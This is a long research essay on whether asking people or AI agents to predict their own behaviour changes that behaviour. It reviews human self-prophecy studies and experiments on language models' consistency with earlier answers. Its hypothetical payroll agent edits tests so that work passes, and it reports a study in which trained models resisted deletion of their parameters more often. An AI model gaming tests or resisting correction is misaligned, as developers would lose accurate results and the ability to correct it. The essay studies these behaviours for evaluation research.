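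Researchers who study oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, worry about the same incentive. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other, so that one gains only what another loses. A predictor would then gain no advantage from a forecast that made the outcome easier for everyone to predict. The paper proves that such predictors have no incentive to influence which action a decision maker takes, and reports that training on this objective worked in a toy environment. An agent that predicts its own behavior is a harder case, because the predictor also acts.

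### True because the agent said it

One reply is that a self-fulfilling prediction is still true, and this is a good point for the developer in the session. If he hears "I will not edit the tests" and plans accordingly, he will be right about nine times in ten, whether the answer reported the agent's behavior or produced it. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points, which are forecasts that match what happens after they are made, as the standard of honesty for a similar reason, since people can base decisions on them.

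Philosophers have discussed the same point when considering Velleman's view that an intention is a self-fulfilling belief. Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XV*, describe an odd consequence of this view. A person can sometimes affirm either of two contradictory statements about what she will do, and she will be right whichever she affirms. Velleman concluded that people have a certain freedom in what to believe about their own actions. *Epistemic freedom revisited* (Antill, 2018) objects that this conflates two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Someone who knows that either belief would come true knows that she will end up with a true one, but she has not yet found out which of the two things will happen.

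Antill's distinction is about what a person may believe, and several philosophers side with Velleman, but the tester can use the distinction without settling that dispute. An agent with b(p) = p works much like a house thermostat. Somebody turns the dial to 20 degrees, and an hour later the room is at 20 degrees. The number on the dial was correct, and anyone in the room can rely on it, but it doesn't show how cold the house gets with the heating off. Similarly, when the payroll agent does what it said it would, that doesn't show how it behaves for customers who never ask it about tests.

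### Keeping one's word

A woman who tells a friend that she will be at the station at six may expect to be there because she has said so and knows she keeps her word, rather than because of what she did on earlier Fridays. This is valuable self-knowledge. If an agent reliably does what it announces, one could argue that its announcements rest on the same knowledge, and that it is unfair to count their influence on its behavior against it.

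The objection is right that how much an agent's words influence its behavior is a fact about the agent. Both the developer and the agent would benefit from knowing that the agent edits the tests in 12% of runs after saying it won't and in 70% after saying it will. Such knowledge also matters when the other evidence is discouraging. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, asks what a smoker should believe about her future when she decides to quit, given her evidence that quitting is difficult. The answer may depend partly on how much her decisions usually affect what she does.

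But an agent can do what it said it would do without knowing that it tends to. When the coin supplied the answers, they came true in 79% of runs. Those answers contained no information about the agent, so the matches came entirely from how the agent responded to them. To test whether the agent knows this about itself, the tester could ask it, in sessions separate from the ones she measures, how often it would edit the tests if nobody had asked what it would do, if it had said it would not, and if it had said it would. Answers close to 40%, 12% and 70% would be far better evidence of self-knowledge than another hundred runs in which it said it would not edit the tests and then did not.

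Researchers can ask a model to predict its behavior in specific cases. In one condition, Blandfort and Pawar told a model how they measured a behavior and asked it to predict its own outcome on each item in a separate request. In another, they described two situations and asked the model in which it would be more likely to take a given action.

On a project where no honest repair can pass every test, the agent might break its refusals half the time. If it knew this, it would refuse less firmly there than on an easy project, perhaps saying "I will try not to". An agent that refuses equally firmly on both may still keep its word often enough to look reliable on average, but the firmness of its refusals does not reflect how likely it is to keep them.

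### Influence on purpose

The remaining objection is that the question's influence is useful in practice. In the invented test, asking the agent about the tests reduced edits from 40% to 13% of runs. If every customer's session also begins with that question, the 40% rate measured without it doesn't apply to any customer.

This is a sound reason to use stated intentions as commitments. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, distinguishes needing an accurate forecast from wanting to influence what happens, and gives the example of doctors who predict an illness in order to prevent it. The doctors succeed when their prediction turns out false. Similarly, an agent might say "I may edit the tests if nothing else works", which leads the developer to lock the test files. The tester would count this as a failed prediction, although the warning helped the developer prevent the edit.

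A commitment should therefore be judged by how often the agent edits the tests, not by how often its behavior matches its statement. The agent edits the tests in 12% of runs when the developer inserts "I will not edit the tests" into the context himself, and in about 15% when he asks the agent what it will do. Asking does slightly worse because the agent announces an edit one time in twenty, and then makes it in 70% of those runs, far more often than if he had not asked. The sentence reduces editing even when the agent did not produce it as a prediction.

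Counting matches can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The center treats only the patients whom a statistical model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when everyone is treated, 70% of slow-tumor patients and 50% of fast-tumor patients live six months, and that without treatment only 30% of fast-tumor patients do. The gap between the groups doubles under the new policy, so the model separates survivors from the others better than before, because the center has withheld treatment from the patients it would have helped.

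They also prove that if such a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has changed nothing that affects patients' outcomes. Similarly, if the payroll agent states 40% and edits the tests in 40% of runs both with and without the exchange, the exchange has had no overall effect on how often it edits them. A stated probability that works as a safeguard, by making the agent edit the tests less often, cannot match both rates.

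The objection also assumes that the statement is always in the model's context during use, so a developer who relies on it has to check that it is still there after a long conversation is summarized.

Training might make a stated intention's influence last even when the intention is not in the context. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on descriptions of what they are, such as "I am my parameters", with no mention of preferences or actions. Models trained on that description rejected the deletion of their parameters 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. All five kinds of description raised resistance to operations that would end the thing described, by 8 to 52 points, while resistance to other operations fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. Because these descriptions were about identity, the experiment only suggests that a trained-in intention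 would affect conduct. If it did, the model would edit tests less often even in sessions where nobody asks for a prediction, and a later "I will not edit the tests" could be accurate about those sessions.

The result of such training depends on what the developer rewards. On a harder project, the agent might edit the tests in 30% of runs after "I will not" and in 95% after "I will". If the developer rewards it for keeping its word, "I will not" earns the reward in 70% of runs and "I will" in 95%, so the agent learns to say that it will edit the tests and then to edit them.

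## What happens when people are asked to predict themselves

In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), an early study of self-fulfilling predictions in people, Steven Sherman asked students at Indiana University to predict whether they would agree if asked to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. 48% said they would, and 31% agreed when they were later asked to do it. Among students who were asked without first making a prediction, only 4% agreed.

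The students' predictions were far above the 4% rate among students who weren't asked to predict, but much closer to what the predictors then did. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. Given the 4% rate, at most 56% of the predictions could have been right about what the same students would have done without being asked, while up to 83% could have matched what they did after being asked.

Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, collected every experiment of this kind they could find. Sherman's experiments are the first three in the table.

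| Act | People in the study | Did it without being asked to predict | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Agree to collect money for charity | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |
| Register to vote, 1984 | 46 | 9% | 71% | 21% |
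| Vote for president, 1984 | 56 | 62% | 100% | 87% |
| Vote in Seattle's general election, 1986 | 1,139 | 87% | 100% | 86% |
| Vote in a Seattle primary, 1987 | 346 | 35% | 83% | 44% |
| Pledge money to one's old university | 390 | 46% | 53% | 46% |
| Use a health club soon afterwards | 142 | 7% | 61% | 14% |
| Resist cheating on a take-home quiz | 81 | 29% | 59% | 51% |

People mostly predicted they would do the respectable thing, and in eight of the ten studies their behavior moved in that direction. Sherman's students became less willing to sing over the telephone and more willing to collect for charity. The predictions were still often wrong. Most of the lapsed health club members said they would go, but few did.

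The average correlation between making a prediction and doing the act was 0.13, which is small by the usual conventions. Spangenberg and Greenwald also report a figure of 0.205, which leaves out the Seattle general election and the university pledges. They argue that turnout in Seattle was already too high to rise much, and that the alumni saw the question as an attempt to get money from them. Both explanations are plausible, but the lower figure is safer because they were made after the results were known and the two excluded studies contained more than half of all the participants.

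When asking people to predict their behavior changes what they do, psychologists now call it the question-behavior effect. Older papers call it self-prophecy or the mere-measurement effect. In these experiments people answer the question and remember their answer, so the measured change combines the effect of being asked with any effect of the answer.

### Getting people to vote

In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned students in Ohio State University dormitories on the evening before the 1984 presidential election. The caller asked each student whether they knew where and when to vote, then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to also ask, "Do you expect that you will vote or not?" All 32 students who got this question said they would vote. Leaving out four students who said they had voted elsewhere, official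 records showed that 26 of 30 in this group voted, compared with 16 of 26 in the other group.

The paper itself lists reasons a skeptic might doubt this result. The sample was small, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance under a stricter version of the statistical test. The same team's experiment on registering to vote found a difference of about ten points, which could easily have been due to chance. The callers also asked students who said yes to give their most important reason, which might itself have made them more likely to vote.

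Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues later tested that possibility in Seattle. *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (1988) reports that turnout in the 1987 primary was 40.0% when callers asked only for a prediction and 41.6% when they also asked for a reason, so the reason made little difference. The prediction had a clear effect only on people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. Of the people in this group who agreed to take part, 59% voted when asked for a prediction and 34% when not asked. The researchers had not expected the effect to be limited to one subgroup, so this finding needs a fresh test. Among people who had voted only once or twice in those five elections, 75% predicted that they would vote, and about a quarter did.

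*Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, a 2003 replication of the Ohio State experiment, used a larger group that was more representative of American voters and found no evidence of the effect. J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* appears to describe the same experiment, run in a New England town of about 50,000 residents.

During the 2008 presidential election, Nickerson and Rogers compared asking people to predict whether they would vote with helping them plan how to do it. They targeted 155,669 voters in Pennsylvania, according to *How to increase voter turnout* (Jarrett, 2010). Asking people whether they would vote raised turnout only marginally. Turnout rose more when callers asked people what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand.

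### Questions about buying and flossing

Companies often ask people what they intend to buy. In 1993 Vicki Morwitz and colleagues found that people who had answered such questions about cars and personal computers later bought them more often than others did. Spangenberg and Greenwald caution that the data came from consumer panels, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a later experiment, Fitzsimons and Morwitz found that asking people about buying a car made them more likely to choose the brand that came to mind most easily. The question was about cars in general, so they were not carrying out a stated intention to buy that brand.

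The effect can reverse when people suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the next week. A week later they reported flossing 10.0 times on average, compared with 6.4 for students not asked. When a note under the question named a fictitious association of dental manufacturers as its sponsor, the average fell to 1.75. Asking about fatty foods cut reported consumption from 4.3 times a week to 2.0, but with a fruit growers' association as the sponsor, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

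Students who say they will floss may report more flossing afterwards without flossing more. But *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) found no significant difference across the wider literature between studies that relied on self-reports and studies that measured behavior objectively.

### How large the effect is

In a meta-analysis of 116 tests, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of the people who aren't asked do something, an effect of that size would mean that roughly 60% of those who are asked do it.

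Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which inflates such averages. Wood and colleagues included only published work, and the small studies reported suspiciously large effects. When they used a standard method to fill in 18 results that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.15, or roughly 56% in the same example.

Rodrigues, O'Brien and French (2015), in *The question-behavior effect*, found an even smaller effect, 0.09, in 33 randomized trials on health. An effect that size would raise a 50% rate to about 54%. They also found significant publication bias and warned that even 0.09 may be too high, partly because some trials also used other techniques to change behavior. Only one of the 41 studies in their review had been registered publicly in advance.

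The two reviews' inclusion criteria may explain some of the gap between their results. Wood and colleagues included only studies that used the field's names for the effect and asked about future behavior. Rodrigues and colleagues accepted any suitable trial that asked about a health behavior or people's thoughts about it, including trials that asked only what people already did. Their focus on health does not explain the gap, because the health studies in Wood and colleagues' set averaged 0.29.

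*A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) covered 104 studies, some of them unpublished. UC Irvine's press release about the review, *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), reports more than two million participants and describes the changes in behavior as consistent and significant. "Consistent" is too strong, given the large differences between studies in Wood and colleagues' data and the failures to find the effect in voters. The average effect is probably small, and Sherman's jump from 4% to 31% is far from typical.

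The effect was larger in the laboratory (0.38) than in the field (0.17). Nearly all the laboratory studies measured behavior immediately after the question and hardly any of the field studies did, so it is hard to separate the effect of the setting from that of the delay. A tester who asks a coding agent what it will do and then gives it the task in the same session is closer to the laboratory case.

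Even a small effect can distort a measurement. Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a trial of a treatment for heavy drinking. If the opening questionnaire makes the untreated group drink less, the treatment will look less effective than it is.

### Why asking might change what people do

One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's conduct conflicts with one's beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks that citizens should vote but has missed several elections. Asking her whether she will vote reminds her of both. She can relieve the discomfort by voting, or by persuading herself that voting isn't very important.

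Some experiments fit this account. The effect was stronger in people who felt more social pressure to do the act, and it weakened after an exercise known to reduce dissonance. But people with a strong preference for consistency did not show a larger effect. Wood and colleagues also rated how uncomfortable a mismatch would be in each of their 116 tests, and the ratings did not predict the size of the effect.

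In this explanation, the woman is uncomfortable because her past conduct falls short of her standards. She doesn't have to care about keeping to the answer she has just given. There is less evidence for the simpler idea that people act as they said they would in order to be consistent with their answer. Spangenberg and colleagues report that researchers tested that idea and found no support for it.

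Another explanation is that the question makes people's attitudes easier to recall, and those attitudes then guide their choices. Morwitz and Fitzsimons found that a general question about buying candy bars made people more likely to choose bars they liked and less likely to choose bars they disliked. This is good evidence for the explanation because the same question moved choices in opposite directions. But asking people directly about their attitudes changes behavior less than asking what they intend to do. Some studies have also found effects a year after the question, when any boost to memory should have faded.

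Sherman suggested that people imagine doing the act when they make the prediction, and that they recall the imagined scene when the occasion arises. Levav and Fitzsimons (2006), in *When Questions Change Behavior*, tested a version of this in three experiments by varying how easy the act was to imagine. They found a larger effect when it was easier. People who dislike fatty food, for instance, should find it easier to picture avoiding it than eating it.

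Wood and colleagues found the opposite pattern across their 116 tests, with smaller effects where ease of imagining was rated higher. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the ratings came from the reviewers and the studies differed in many other ways, but there were only three experiments. More than one process may be involved, and Spangenberg and colleagues doubt that any single theory explains all the results.

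### Standing by what one has said

In *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann studied more directly whether people stick to an earlier statement. Participants in an estimation task received useful information before giving their final answer. Those who had stated an estimate before receiving the information made less use of it. Falk and Zimmermann argue that people value consistency because it makes them look capable.

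This resembles a consistency bias, since the participants held on to an earlier answer when they had good reason to revise it. But their answers were about a fact about the world, so the experiment doesn't show that people would stick as firmly to a prediction about themselves.

A stated intention can also make people try less hard. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues asked people with ambitions such as becoming a lawyer to write down what they intended to do toward that goal. When another person took notice of what they had written, they put less effort into carrying it out. Gollwitzer's explanation is that the recognition already made them feel closer to who they wanted to become. The effect appeared only in people strongly committed to the goal, so it doesn't suggest that announcing an intention always reduces effort.

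Wood and colleagues cite evidence that people pursue such intentions with little effort as one reason to expect that asking for a prediction will change behavior more than asking about an intention. The average effect was larger for predictions (0.29) than for intentions (0.12), but the difference was not statistically significant. All the studies that asked only about intentions took place in the field, and most measured behavior long afterwards, which is associated with smaller effects in any case.

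### An answer that nobody can take back

Experimenters can choose whether to ask people for a prediction, but they cannot make people forget their answer. The studies of voters and students therefore have no group of people who were asked for a prediction and then acted without remembering their answer.

Researchers have partly addressed this problem. In the 1987 Seattle primary, some callers asked only whether voters knew where their polling place was, which brought up the election without asking for a prediction. Turnout among these voters was 31.0%, against 36.3% among people who were asked about a football game, so a reminder of the election evidently wasn't enough to raise turnout. But asking about a polling place differs from asking whether someone will vote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer.

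In one experiment, Spangenberg and Greenwald gave about 400 students the surnames and first initials of famous people, such as "J. Carson", and told them to guess the first name when they didn't know it. Before starting, some students had to predict whether they would guess mostly male names, mostly female names or both equally. About 73% of these students' wrong guesses were male names, compared with 78% for the rest.

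Among students who had already done a similar task, the shift was about the same size whether they had predicted mostly male names or an equal split. This suggests that being asked to predict affected them more than what they predicted. But the students chose their own answers, so those who predicted an equal split may already have differed from the others. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to assign predictions at random and have each student remember the assigned one as her own, which is hard to arrange with people.

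A tester can remove a language model's answer from the context or replace it with another, as in the invented payroll test. This lets the tester measure the effect of the question separately from the effect of the answer.

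## Do models keep to their own earlier words?

Several teams have hidden, replaced or relabeled a model's earlier answer and then measured what the model did next. They mostly used quiz questions, opinions and investment decisions. Earlier output can strongly influence a model to stay consistent with it, but sometimes it has no effect or the opposite effect. None of these experiments tested a stated intention such as "I will not edit the tests."

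### Three routes from earlier words to later ones

The simplest reason a model would keep to its earlier words is that it continues patterns, since most text fits with what comes before it. After "I will not edit the tests", a passage in which the agent leaves them alone is more likely than one in which it rewrites them. This applies no matter who wrote the sentence, so the same words in a pasted document should have a similar effect.

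A model can also infer from its earlier replies what kind of speaker it is writing as. An agent that has refused to edit tests sounds like a careful engineer, and a careful engineer would not delete the error log either. The inference can therefore extend beyond editing tests. It depends on the agent itself having refused, because one engineer's caution is weak evidence about another's.

The third route is to treat an earlier answer as evidence of the truth. If an agent reported an hour ago that the payroll program rounds to the nearest cent, it probably read the relevant file first, so checking again at every step would waste effort.

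How much weight a model should give its earlier answer depends on how that answer was produced. Suppose a model gives option B a 70% chance of being right, picks its answer by a random draw with those odds, and draws B. If it later gets the same question with that answer above it, it should still give B a 70% chance, because it can work out that figure from the question and the draw added no information. But if the earlier answer came from long reasoning that is no longer in the context, it deserves more weight, because it sums up work the model can no longer access.

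A model has a consistency bias if its earlier answer influences it more than the answer's reliability justifies. Either of the first two routes could produce this bias. To detect it, an experimenter needs a case where she knows roughly how reliable the earlier answer is.

### The latitudes of cities

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma had to reply at once with a letter, and it was right about three quarters of the time.

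The experimenters then asked Gemma the question again, either leaving its first answer in place or replacing it with "xx". They also gave it advice that they had invented and attributed to a second language model. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer, and the experimenters described the adviser's accuracy at one of six levels, from 50% (chance) to 100%. These combinations made 36 conditions, and Gemma faced 2,000 questions in each.

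With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched to the other option in 32.5% of cases. With the answer visible, it switched in 13.1%.

In the runs where the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never switched when it could see its first answer. When it couldn't, the published averages imply that it switched in roughly 12% of cases, which is unsurprising because it draws its answers partly at random. Its average confidence, which the experimenters measured from the probabilities it gave to the two letters, was almost exactly right when the first answer was hidden and 21 percentage points too high when it was visible. This increase is a consistency bias, because Gemma had given the first answer without any reasoning and should have given it almost no weight as evidence.

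Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was merely copying its earlier answer. In a separate task, it had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, which it could always do. Gemma switched answers in 8.8% of cases when its own correct answer was visible, and in 74.5% when the experimenters had replaced that answer with the wrong one. It evidently processed the question again and corrected most of the planted errors, but it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. However, these figures average over all the kinds of advice, some of which supported the error.

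Another possibility was that Gemma gives more weight to its context than to what it learned in training. To test this, the experimenters invented cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the context, so that Gemma could read the facts there, as it could its first answer when that was visible. Gemma switched answers in 17.2% of cases with its first answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden, similar to the earlier results.

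Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, and the gap vanished. Gemma switched in 33.2% of cases with that answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This counts against the first route, because the same letter was still in the context and simply continuing the pattern should have favored it. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

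That conclusion goes a little too far, because the prompt in this version also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the main experiment gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer. Gemma could have discounted the other model's answer because of the warning, because it came from another model, or both. Even so, another model of similar size should be right about as often as Gemma, so a reasoner who used earlier answers purely as evidence would have treated the two much more alike.

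### When somebody disagrees

The larger Gemma 3 27B and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also kept to their answers more when they could see them. Averaged over all kinds of advice, a visible answer reduced switching by 15 to 25 percentage points in these models. The results look less uniform when the adviser disagreed:

| Model | Switched after opposing advice, own answer hidden | Switched after opposing advice, own answer visible |
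|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When the adviser gave no answer, GPT-4o changed its own answer only 0.7% of the time if that answer was visible, compared with 35.2% if it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, seeing its own answer hardly affected how often GPT-4o changed it. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice, so the experimenters could not continue the comparison.

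The figures for o1-preview should be interpreted differently because the model reasons at length before it replies, and the second prompt included its first answer without that reasoning. The first answer therefore provided some evidence, and part of the model's tendency to keep it may have been justified. Kumaran and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the model's probabilities.

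The models that stuck too firmly to their own answers also gave way too easily when contradicted. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the correct drop in confidence. If Gemma is 90% confident in B and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A, its confidence in B should fall to 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%. It should therefore stay with B. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

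When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B usually switched unless its confidence was far higher than the adviser's accuracy. It needed to be 96% confident to keep its answer more often than not against an adviser with 70% accuracy, and 92% confident against one with 60% accuracy. Even when the adviser had 50% accuracy, which provides no information about a two-way choice, Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. The ratio for opposing advice was 2.4 in GPT-4o and 3.4 in the larger Gemma.

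Kumaran and colleagues have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026) with both conclusions unchanged. Together, these conclusions suggest that the payroll agent might keep to its refusal while nobody challenges it, then abandon it at the first objection. A developer's message such as "Are you sure those tests are right?" could influence the agent more than its own earlier refusal.

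### Later tests on newer models

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, also varied who had supposedly given an earlier answer. They tested eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models first answered on a seven-point scale. They then saw each dilemma again with a position they had not favored, described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI.

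Models adopted a position on a moral dilemma more readily when the prompt called it their own earlier answer than when it attributed it to another AI. The difference was large in older models and smaller in newer ones. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a model has less reason to treat an earlier answer as evidence of a fact, and the other AI's answer should have counted for about as much as its own. The result therefore supports the idea that models give an answer more weight because it is theirs. However, the prompt only told the model what it had answered, and a reply in the model's own turn might affect it differently.

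A side experiment suggests that some newer models are not swayed by contradiction as Gemma was. Wang and Koch repeated part of their work with factual questions that the models already tended to answer correctly. Arguments for the wrong answer never moved Qwen-3.7-Max, a recent model from Alibaba, toward it. The two results are compatible because these questions were easier for the models than the latitudes were for Gemma.

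A model's earlier answer does not always make a matching later answer more likely. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted "Yes" or "No" as a model's own reply to one question and measured the effect on its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, "Is chess a sport?" was followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" The two conversations differed only in the planted token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. In 21 of 22 open models, with between half a billion and 73 billion parameters, the planted answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the remaining model, which was very small, the shift was 71 points.

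More surprisingly, in 15 of the 19 models trained as assistants, a planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely on more than half of the question pairs. Some of this shift makes sense, because opposite answers can be consistent in meaning. Somebody who has called chess a sport might well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the direction of the shift could also change with the instructions, even when the questions stayed the same. One version of Qwen3-4B moved toward its planted answer on 12% of pairs when the instructions asked it to reply as a member of the public taking a survey, and on 81% when they described it as a helpful assistant. The other five models that Armstrong checked in this way responded much more similarly under the two descriptions.

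That reversal fits the second route better than the first, because the text to be continued was nearly the same but the speaker had changed. Armstrong also examined the models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers. Having said "Yes" rather than "No" shifts these numbers in a characteristic direction. Removing that one direction, which was the same across all topics, eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. Whether the effect was positive or negative depended mainly on the second question. The models seem to carry forward a general signal of having affirmed or denied something, and its effect on later answers depends on the question. This is a cruder process than working out what one answer implies for the next. But the signal may reflect more than the earlier answer, because removing it also changed how a few models answered questions asked on their own.

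Armstrong did not attribute the planted answers to anyone else, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect depends on their being presented as the model's own. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that saying "I will not" always makes an agent less likely to do something. In Ozer and Nti's study, later answers also moved away from the calm ones already in the conversation.

### Essays about Putin

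In the experiments so far, both responses were short answers. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o write a whole essay praising or criticizing Vladimir Putin, or one about an unrelated topic in statistics. Then they asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, on topics such as his leadership and economic record. The method comes from research on cognitive dissonance, which has found that people who argue for a view they reject often move toward it, especially if they believe they chose to argue for it.

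Before GPT-4o rated anything, the experimenters told it to set the essay aside and answer from its broad knowledge, but its ratings still followed the essay. In the first study, with 150 runs, they were one standard deviation higher after a favorable essay than after the neutral one, and one standard deviation lower after a critical essay.

The second study, with 900 runs, varied the request. In half of the runs, the experimenters ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. The average ratings, in standard deviations, were:

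| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Critical of Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between favorable and critical | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The appearance of choice widened the gap by about a third. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 grade all 600 essays about Putin to check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose. Controlling for the grades did not noticeably reduce the effect.

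An essay that GPT-4o writes on request gives the model no new information, so it should not have changed the ratings. Lehr and colleagues concede that much of the shift could come from what they call a context window effect, in which favorable text makes further favorable text more likely. But they argue that this could not explain the effect of choice, which they take as a sign of something that functions like a human self.

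This is the weak step in their argument. Among people, someone who freely chooses to write in praise of a politician is more likely to admire him than someone who is told to. A model that learned this pattern from human writing would infer from a freely chosen essay praising Putin that its writer admires him more, and would rate him more favorably. It could do this without a drive to be consistent or a self that cares about its choices. Neither study had GPT-4o read the same essay under another writer's name, which would have helped separate these explanations.

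GPT-4o also differed from people, who usually shift their views little or not at all when they write under orders. It showed three-quarters of its gap even when it had no choice. Most of its behavior looks like continuation of the text, with a smaller part that depends on who seems to have made the choice.

Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that agents favored options they had chosen, and more strongly when they perceived themselves to be in control. The bias varied greatly in size with the wording of the prompt and how much context the agents kept, and it may be smaller in larger models. A stated intention is presented as the agent's own decision, so these findings give some reason to expect it to influence behavior more than an answer the agent was instructed to give.

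### Putting more money into a failing division

People often invest more in a project because they have already invested in it, even after it starts to fail. Management researchers call this escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, participants put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran that experiment on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Playing a financial executive, o4-mini first gave $10 million to one of two divisions. It then learned how the company had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million. In a comparison group, a predecessor had made the first choice.

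| Who made the first choice | Chosen division then declined | Chosen division then improved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The amounts are what o4-mini gave the division that had received the first investment. It moved most of the money away from a failing division, and gave it slightly less when o4-mini had made the first choice itself. This is the reverse of the human pattern. In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who wanted to put more money into his own failing choice, and it supported him in none of 500 runs.

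The small difference between the rows is weak evidence. In the runs where o4-mini had made the first choice, it was also told that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on good judgment, which could have made it more cautious. Its training data may also have included this well-known case. But the results don't support the idea that a model will stand by its own decision after clear evidence that the decision was bad.

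Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other settings. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals over three rounds of messages, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one made the decision and the other only advised. This difference suggests that the social setting mattered, perhaps because equals tend to agree with each other.

In the other setting, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. It gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the model had not chosen or said anything before this decision, because the experimenters had written the whole history into its instructions. They had also given the executive stock options tied to the division, a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. This is an example of the second route, because o4-mini was convincingly playing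 a character whom the experimenters had given strong motives to protect his division.

Safety researchers have also studied whether a model that grants a small request becomes more willing to grant a larger one later in the same conversation.

### Building on one's own mistakes

If models keep to their earlier output, they should also keep to their earlier errors. Even without this tendency, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes 100 steps without an error in only 37% of jobs. The tendency would make matters worse by making the agent less likely to correct an error even when signs of it are visible.

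Armstrong cites earlier research in which models failed to correct their own reasoning errors without external feedback. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply a concept when they produce something and when they later evaluate it. The more consistent models also tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes. This compares different models, so it does not show that making a given model more consistent would make it err more. But the finding gives developers a reason to doubt an agent's review of its own work, and the paper suggests that some highly consistent models may need human or external checks instead.

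Some apparent cases of an error locking itself in are weak evidence. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked one open model whether a user should walk or drive, where driving was correct. The model was wrong in 17 of 20 runs with the bare question, and in all 20 when the prompt required a structured answer with an early slot for the action. The paper suggests that the slot locked the answer in, but the slot can explain at most three of the errors, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

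A model's own text can improve what it does next. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) gave two small models 64 numbers drawn at random around a set mean and asked them to continue. When the mean was 10, the first number Llama-3.1-8B produced averaged about −2. The experimenters then gave it 64 numbers it had generated itself, and its next number averaged 9.4. Llama's own numbers also helped when the mean was 50, but they made its next number slightly worse when the mean was −30. Qwen-2.5-7B showed no clear difference. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement to a model's own text being more familiar to it than human text, which makes it less uncertain about what it should be doing.

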